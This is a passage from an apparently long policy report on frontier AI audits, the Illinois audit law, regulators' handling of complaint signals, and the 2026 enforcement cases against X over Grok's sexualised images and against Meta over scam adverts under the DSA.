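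Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. From level 3 upwards, somebody other than the company would have to pay the auditor, which would remove one of the main conflicts of interest in Gujarat's old system.

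An accurate audit can still mislead if readers apply it too widely. An auditor may correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well protected, while a business customer has a version with weaker filters. The company may connect the chatbot to new tools a week after the audit. Or the chatbot may be secure while the servers that store the model are not, so a thief could copy the model and run it without filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. At level 2, auditors would also confirm that the model they tested is the one the public uses.

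### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. The requirement applies from January 2028 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Developers must publish the audit results on their websites, so skipping an audit would be easy to detect. Most developers will therefore probably commission one, and the law's value will depend on how good the audits are.

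The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The law still leaves auditors an incentive to write favourable reports in order to win next year's contract. Random assignment of auditors addressed this problem in Gujarat.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes can undermine independence. Such control would also make it much harder for a second auditor to retrace the first one's work.

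The auditor's report must describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, and any material deviations
- the developer's internal controls
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the people involved and their conflicts of interest

The lead auditor has to sign the report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring a signature improves results, so this may help. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

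Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues say it covers the developer's obligations under the Act, while DLA Piper (2026) says it covers only the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk. The bill's wording supports DLA Piper's reading. The frameworks section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor would therefore have to check that the developer has a procedure for identifying incidents, but apparently not that it reported each one. This gap is serious because outsiders can rarely notice a missing incident report.

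Developers also write their own frameworks. If a developer promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards", an auditor may find full compliance but learn very little about safety.

### Missing criteria and too few auditors

The Illinois law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no detailed set of criteria for frontier AI has general acceptance. The Transparency Coalition calls NIST's AI Risk Management Framework the only generally recognised framework, and it is voluntary. NIST has also drafted TEVV-Athlon, a framework for evaluating AI systems. Marks (2026) notes that it contains no standard list of tests, and warns companies not to turn it into another checklist. A fixed list would go out of date quickly, but if no criteria are fixed, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company without either making a mistake.

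AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, published it in December 2025 under the full title "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still cited version 1 in November 2026. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires that payment not depend on results, that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest such as financial dependence, and that they be free to choose their own methods and measures of success.

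Several of AEF-1's co-authors work for evaluators such as Transluce and METR, so they know where developers tend to interfere, but they are also writing rules for their own profession. A contract that follows AEF-1 makes it harder for a company to dictate the result, but it does not specify how safe a model has to be, and it cannot secure independence by itself. An evaluator with no shares in a developer may still need the developer's permission to test its next model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that independence also depends on who controls the computing power, the data and access to the model, and for how long.

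Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer more concrete criteria. Their framework includes interview questions for everyone from managers to the people a system affects, and a rubric for grading each stage of the system's development and use. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. This is good early evidence that auditors can use the framework, but a larger trial is needed to show whether different auditors would give the same system the same grade.

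Qualified people are also scarce. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading audits of those companies, but would let them assist if they disclosed their holdings. They also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other fields commonly limit each client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's income. At 10 per cent, an audit firm would need at least ten clients. Unless it also worked for other kinds of company, that might mean nearly every frontier developer.

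MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that the 2028 start date gave the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Other states have begun to help. The Transparency Coalition reports that California will convene working groups to set standards and will ban unregistered auditors from offering AI audits, while Virginia is studying a licence. Registration could keep out incompetent firms, but the field would still have to build its expertise.

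### Whether early audits give false comfort

A weak audit could do more harm than no audit if people trust it too much. A level 1 audit may take three weeks, cover a single system and rely heavily on the company's own statements. The company could still advertise its AI as "independently audited", and a hospital might then skip its own checks. Similar confusion has already led METR to explain, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was an informal pilot and so should not be considered an audit.

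Brundage and colleagues accept that some professions would not call level 1 work an audit, but argue that it still provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment. Readers can judge how much better if the report states the level of assurance, the scope and anything the company refused to show. Early audits also provide the trained people and the lessons about bad methods that deeper audits will need.

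This reply is persuasive as long as the limits appear wherever the result does. The Illinois law requires the auditor to describe the methods and information behind the report, but not to state a level of assurance. A buyer who reads only the developer's summary may therefore miss how little the auditor checked. A required sentence at the top of the summary, such as "the auditor did not test for deliberate concealment", would take almost no effort to add.

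Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator considered the audits unreliable and reviewed most of them as a formality, so an honest report had little more effect than a false one. Flattering audits of AI companies could also discredit careful auditors in this way. Rechecking a random share of audits from the first year and publishing the results would at least show readers which auditors to trust.

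## Turning monitoring into regulatory and enforcement decisions

An accurate report achieves little if the regulator treats it as a formality, as Gujarat's did with most of its pollution audits. To act on a report, a regulator needs stronger evidence at each step from the first sign of trouble to a decision that will survive a challenge in court.

### From signal to sanction

A signal is any information that suggests a system may be causing harm, such as a cluster of complaints, an outside count or a news story. Regulators get more signals than they can investigate, so they begin with triage, deciding which ones to look at first. The table follows the case that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened against X over Grok's sexualised images of real people. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) and a February update (Ofcom, 2026) set out the procedure.

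| Step | Evidence it needs | Ofcom and X |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | A credible report of serious harm | News reports described undressed images of women and children |
| First request for information | A reason to ask | Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and wanted an answer by 9 January |
| Investigation | Suspicion; proof can come later | Ofcom opened a case on 12 January, citing "widespread reports", and sent legally binding requests the following week |
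| Provisional finding | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that the company has broken the law | Ofcom has not reached this step |
| Final decision | Findings that hold up after the company has replied | Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Court order | A serious, continuing breach, and a risk of significant harm that justifies the order | A court could make internet providers block X, or make advertisers and payment firms withdraw |
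| Follow-up | Proof that the remedy works and goes on working | X already sends Ofcom quarterly reports in a separate matter |

Outside evidence is most useful in the early steps, where a rough figure is enough. Ofcom did not need to know whether Grok had posted 2 million or 3 million sexualised images before it asked X for an explanation. Later, Ofcom mainly has to decide whether X took proportionate measures to prevent illegal images, and for that it needs X's own records.

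Companies must answer Ofcom's binding requests accurately, completely and on time. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced a £700,000 fine for a pornography provider that had no age checks, and a further £30,000 fine for ignoring such a request. A £30,000 fine would hardly deter a large company.

A regulator needs further evidence to judge whether a company has kept its promises. In May, X made Ofcom several promises about illegal hate and terrorist content. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that X's first quarterly report showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X took illegal content down. A company can speed up its reviews by doing them less carefully, so a regulator should also check a sample of the decisions.

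The EU's procedure under the DSA is similar. The Commission publishes preliminary findings, the company reads the file and replies, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services before it decides. This takes a long time. According to Cook and Chan, the Commission had investigated X for two years before it imposed the 2025 fine.

### Ranking complaints without usage data

Suppose a regulator has received 200 reports about one chatbot and 2,000 about all the others, and no company has disclosed how many people use its product. Self-harm is the subject of 30 of the 200 reports and 60 of the 2,000. Drug regulators have a similar problem, because they receive reports of side effects without knowing exactly how many patients took each drug. One of their tools is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of reports that concern a particular harm:

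(30 / 200) / (60 / 2,000) = 0.15 / 0.03 = 5

The share of reports that concern self-harm is therefore five times as high for this chatbot as for the others. If the shares were equal, only about 6 of this chatbot's 200 reports would concern self-harm. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio is 3.3 to 7.6, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to look more closely when there are at least three reports, the ratio is 2 or more, and the difference is statistically significant.

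A ratio based on fewer reports is less certain. If 3 of 20 reports concerned self-harm, the ratio would also be 5, but the interval would run from 1.7 to 14.6. A regulator could rank signals by the lower end of the interval, then move the most severe harms up the list. It should still expect false alarms, because 50 chatbots and 20 kinds of harm give 1,000 ratios, and about 25 of them would have an interval entirely above 1 even if the chatbots did not differ.

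The ratio does not measure risk, because it is calculated without the number of people who use each product. It would be 5 whether the chatbot had 10 million users and the others 200 million, or the chatbot had 200 million and the others 100 million. In the first case, there would be 3 self-harm reports per million users for the chatbot and 0.3 for the others, so the chatbot's rate would be ten times as high. In the second, the figures would be 0.15 and 0.6, so the chatbot's rate would be a quarter of the others'.

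Complaints about other subjects also affect the ratio. If a billing fault brought in 800 more reports about the chatbot, self-harm would account for 30 of 1,000 reports and the ratio would fall to 1, although users would be no safer. News coverage of a suicide may prompt people to report older cases. A chatbot sold as a companion for lonely people may have more users who were already at risk.

A ratio of 5 is still a good reason to read the 30 reports, check whether they began after a particular update, and ask the company how many of its conversations touch on self-harm. If the signal turns out to be false, the company has lost a few days' work. A false signal would do much more harm if the regulator published the ratios as a safety ranking or based a fine on them.

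### Grok from January to December 2026

In the Grok case, Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations within weeks, but neither had reached a decision by early December.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | xAI, Grok's developer, makes image generation and editing available to all users, and many ask Grok to undress people |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X |
| 9 January | X limits image generation by Grok's public account to paying users |
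| 12 January | Ofcom opens its investigation |
| 14 January | X says it has stopped the account from editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 16 January | California's attorney general, who has already opened an investigation, orders xAI to stop and to confirm its steps within five days |
| 22 January | The CCDH and The New York Times publish their estimates |
| 23 January | A group of 35 US attorneys general demands further action from xAI |
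| 26 January | The European Commission opens its investigation |
| 26 March | A court in Amsterdam rules against X and xAI |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its case to illegal content |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue Elon Musk's companies |
| Early December | An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools takes effect |

Ofcom found a different problem during its case. Under certain conditions, account holders who had not proved they were adults could see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children without making any findings. Ofcom plans to publish another update before the end of the year.

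In February, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was still asking for confirmation that the conduct had stopped. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports his view that xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers generate some sexualised content.

The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits rely on consumer protection law. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the states accuse the companies of leaving out standard safeguards to win users and then misleading the public about the January changes. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok.

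Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and will have to prove at trial how many there were. A thousand violations would cost the companies $2.5 million, and 100,000 would cost $250 million. The CCDH's estimate of 3 million images is worldwide, so it does not show how many images people in Virginia made or saw. The state will probably need the companies' records to count the violations.

### What the outside evidence changed

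The best-known estimates did not cause X's restrictions. The CCDH published its figures eight days after X announced the second restriction, as Engadget's report shows. The New York Times (2026) noted that Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had already started investigations.

Earlier pressure may well have had an effect. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that X introduced its first restriction on 9 January, the day of Ofcom's deadline. The second came two days after Ofcom opened its case. But journalists, victims and several governments were complaining at the same time, so outsiders cannot tell whose pressure led to the restrictions.

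News reports prompted official action, since Ofcom gives them as its reason for investigating. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that the British government also responded by promising to urgently bring into force a ban on creating intimate images without consent, and the ban took effect on 6 February.

Official letters and lawsuits also cited outside counts, sometimes inaccurately. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) refers to "the 20,000 images generated by xAI" in the last week of December. The figure almost certainly comes from AI Forensics, which only sampled 20,000 images, so the wording greatly understates Grok's output. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites another analysis that found 6,700 sexually suggestive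 images an hour over one day. The CCDH's average was about 11,400 an hour, over a different period and with its own definition.

City of Baltimore (2026), in a lawsuit against the companies, was more careful and kept the words "is estimated to" when quoting the CCDH. Small errors do little harm in a letter that demands action, but in court a defendant could use them to cast doubt on the rest of the evidence. These figures made the officials' case more concrete, but they may not have changed any decision, because California was already investigating.

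A much smaller piece of evidence had the clearest effect. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, took X and xAI to court in Amsterdam. At the hearing on 12 March, xAI's lawyers said that strict safeguards had been in place since 20 January and denied that Grok still allowed such images. But PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* reports that Offlimits had screenshots from 9 March showing that Grok could still turn a photograph of a real person into a sexualised video.

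According to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*, the court ruled against the companies because reasonable doubt remained about their claim to have made such content impossible. It banned the use of Grok to undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still misuse it in this way. The European Audiovisual Observatory gives the penalty for disobeying as €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

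One successful test was so damaging because xAI had made the absolute claim that Grok no longer produced these images. If xAI had said that its filters blocked 99.9 per cent of such requests, one video would not have disproved it, and Offlimits would have needed thousands of attempts. xAI also argued that it could not prevent all abuse and should not be punished for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). That position is more realistic but hard to reconcile with its absolute claim.

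The European Commission opened its investigation four days after the CCDH published its estimate. The timing alone is weak evidence of a connection, especially because other authorities had acted before the estimate existed.

### What X and Meta wrote about their own risks

The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as low risk, on the grounds that X's controls were managing it.

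Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The argument is convincing for Grok's public account, which posted its images on X, but less so for Grok's separate app. Vergnolle wants the Commission to say clearly which systems a platform must include in its assessment.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission published preliminary findings against Meta over scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says that millions of these adverts appeared billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures to make it seem that those figures had profited from an investment.

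Meta's own reports helped the regulator in this case. Meta had identified scam adverts as a risk, and comparing its first four annual reports for the two platforms showed that the risk stayed largely unchanged, which a single report could not have shown. The Commission took this as a sign that Meta had failed to learn from experience. For example, it says Meta did not introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that posted scam adverts in bulk. The Commission also used public evidence from outsiders, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators.

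The Commission suggests that Meta verify who its advertisers are, make it easier to report large numbers of scams, train its reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks. After more than two and a half years, the case has reached the stage where Meta can examine the file and reply. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Other companies could conclude from these two cases that it is safer to omit a risk than to report it. Meta wrote about a risk and its reports became evidence against it, while X left Grok out and gave the Commission less to quote. To avoid rewarding omission, regulators need to punish a missing assessment at least as severely as a poor one.

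The European Commission may be able to decide part of its Grok case on whether X sent it a required report. A platform must send the Commission a special risk report before introducing a feature with a critical impact on the platform's risks, and *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) includes this duty among the subjects of the case. It is much easier to establish whether X sent the report than whether its safeguards were good enough. Ofcom is also examining companies' risk assessments, and its *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026) opened in October.

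### Disclosure now, limits later

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it does not set a minimum level of safety for models. Its supporters defend this approach as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Bommasani and colleagues called it "trust but verify". Ziosi, Scott Singer and others develop the argument in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53.

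If lawmakers regulate AI too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, people may suffer serious harm. California's SB 53 lets AI companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety measures and requires them to disclose what they do. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use the findings to write better rules.

Some of this evidence could be useful even without new rules, because existing regulators may already have the power to deal with problems that incident reports reveal, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. The lawsuits over Grok support this, since Virginia and Oregon are suing under ordinary consumer protection law.

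The main objection is that disclosure may replace limits. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it. SB 53 contains no such prohibition, so a company can accurately describe a serious risk and still release the model if its own framework allows this. Lawmakers who have passed one AI safety law may also feel less pressure to pass another. Because AI changes so quickly, a company can always argue that the evidence is out of date and that the state should wait for more.

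The Carnegie report replies that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and calls for California to strengthen independent evaluation. Another argument in its favour is that enforcing limits also requires information. For instance, a state could not enforce a maximum rate of dangerous answers without a reliable way to measure it.

This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it does not show that limits will follow. The evidence so far also looks thin, since California decided that even the breach of Hugging Face did not require a report. Lawmakers could partly answer the objection by deciding in advance what would trigger the next step. For example, they might require a state agency to propose binding rules if developers reported two losses of control within a year.

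The Carnegie report discloses that some of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. One writer now works for Anthropic, another works for the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser works for OpenAI.

### The powers and resources regulators lack

In the Grok case, the Online Safety Act covered only part of the problem. Ofcom explained in February that the Act applies to images people share with other users, but generally not to those a chatbot makes in a private conversation. If such images are pornographic, the provider must check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, but not the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into both X and xAI.

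Ofcom also has limited means to act quickly. During the 11 days that the CCDH studied, Grok posted an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, so even a short delay mattered. In October, Oliver Griffiths, who heads Ofcom's work on online safety, wrote to a House of Lords committee and suggested several changes. The table is based on his letter, Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*.

| Problem | Present law | Suggested change |
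|---|---|---|
| A site blocks British users or goes offline, but could easily return | Ofcom cannot seek a court order once the breach has stopped | Allow orders in advance |
| A company does not pay its fine | Ofcom cannot get an order for this reason alone | Allow orders for non-payment |
| Serious harm is happening now | An interim order takes about as much evidence as a full one | Accept grounds for suspicion if the case is urgent and the harm serious |
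| A blocked site reappears at a new address | The law does not clearly let Ofcom extend the order | State that it can |
| Going to court takes too long | Only a court can impose these measures | Let Ofcom itself order urgent temporary action, with safeguards |

The third and fifth changes would have been the most useful in January, but they also carry the greatest risk. Blocking all of X on suspicion would cut off much lawful speech, and Ofcom says that blocking orders could affect freedom of expression. A power to suspend a single feature, such as Grok's editing of photographs of real people, would do much less damage if the suspicion was wrong.

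Collecting fines is another problem. By October, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2 per cent of the total. Most of the early cases involved small companies based abroad, so this record is weak evidence of whether X or Meta would pay. Griffiths thinks larger companies are more likely to pay, and many have assets in Britain that Ofcom could pursue.

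RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026) explains that once the European Commission opens formal proceedings, national regulators in the EU can no longer take enforcement action over the same suspected breaches. This prevents parallel cases in 27 countries, but it also stops national regulators from stepping in if the Commission is slow. The Dutch order was possible because Offlimits went to a civil court.

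Regulators are also beginning to collect more evidence themselves. Bonta is building an AI accountability programme in California. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom planned to test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced regular research from the summer, in which staff use fictional accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds to see what social media and video services show those accounts. Ofcom is also studying AI chatbots. If it already has trained staff and test accounts, it could repeat an outsider's test within days and keep its own record of the result.
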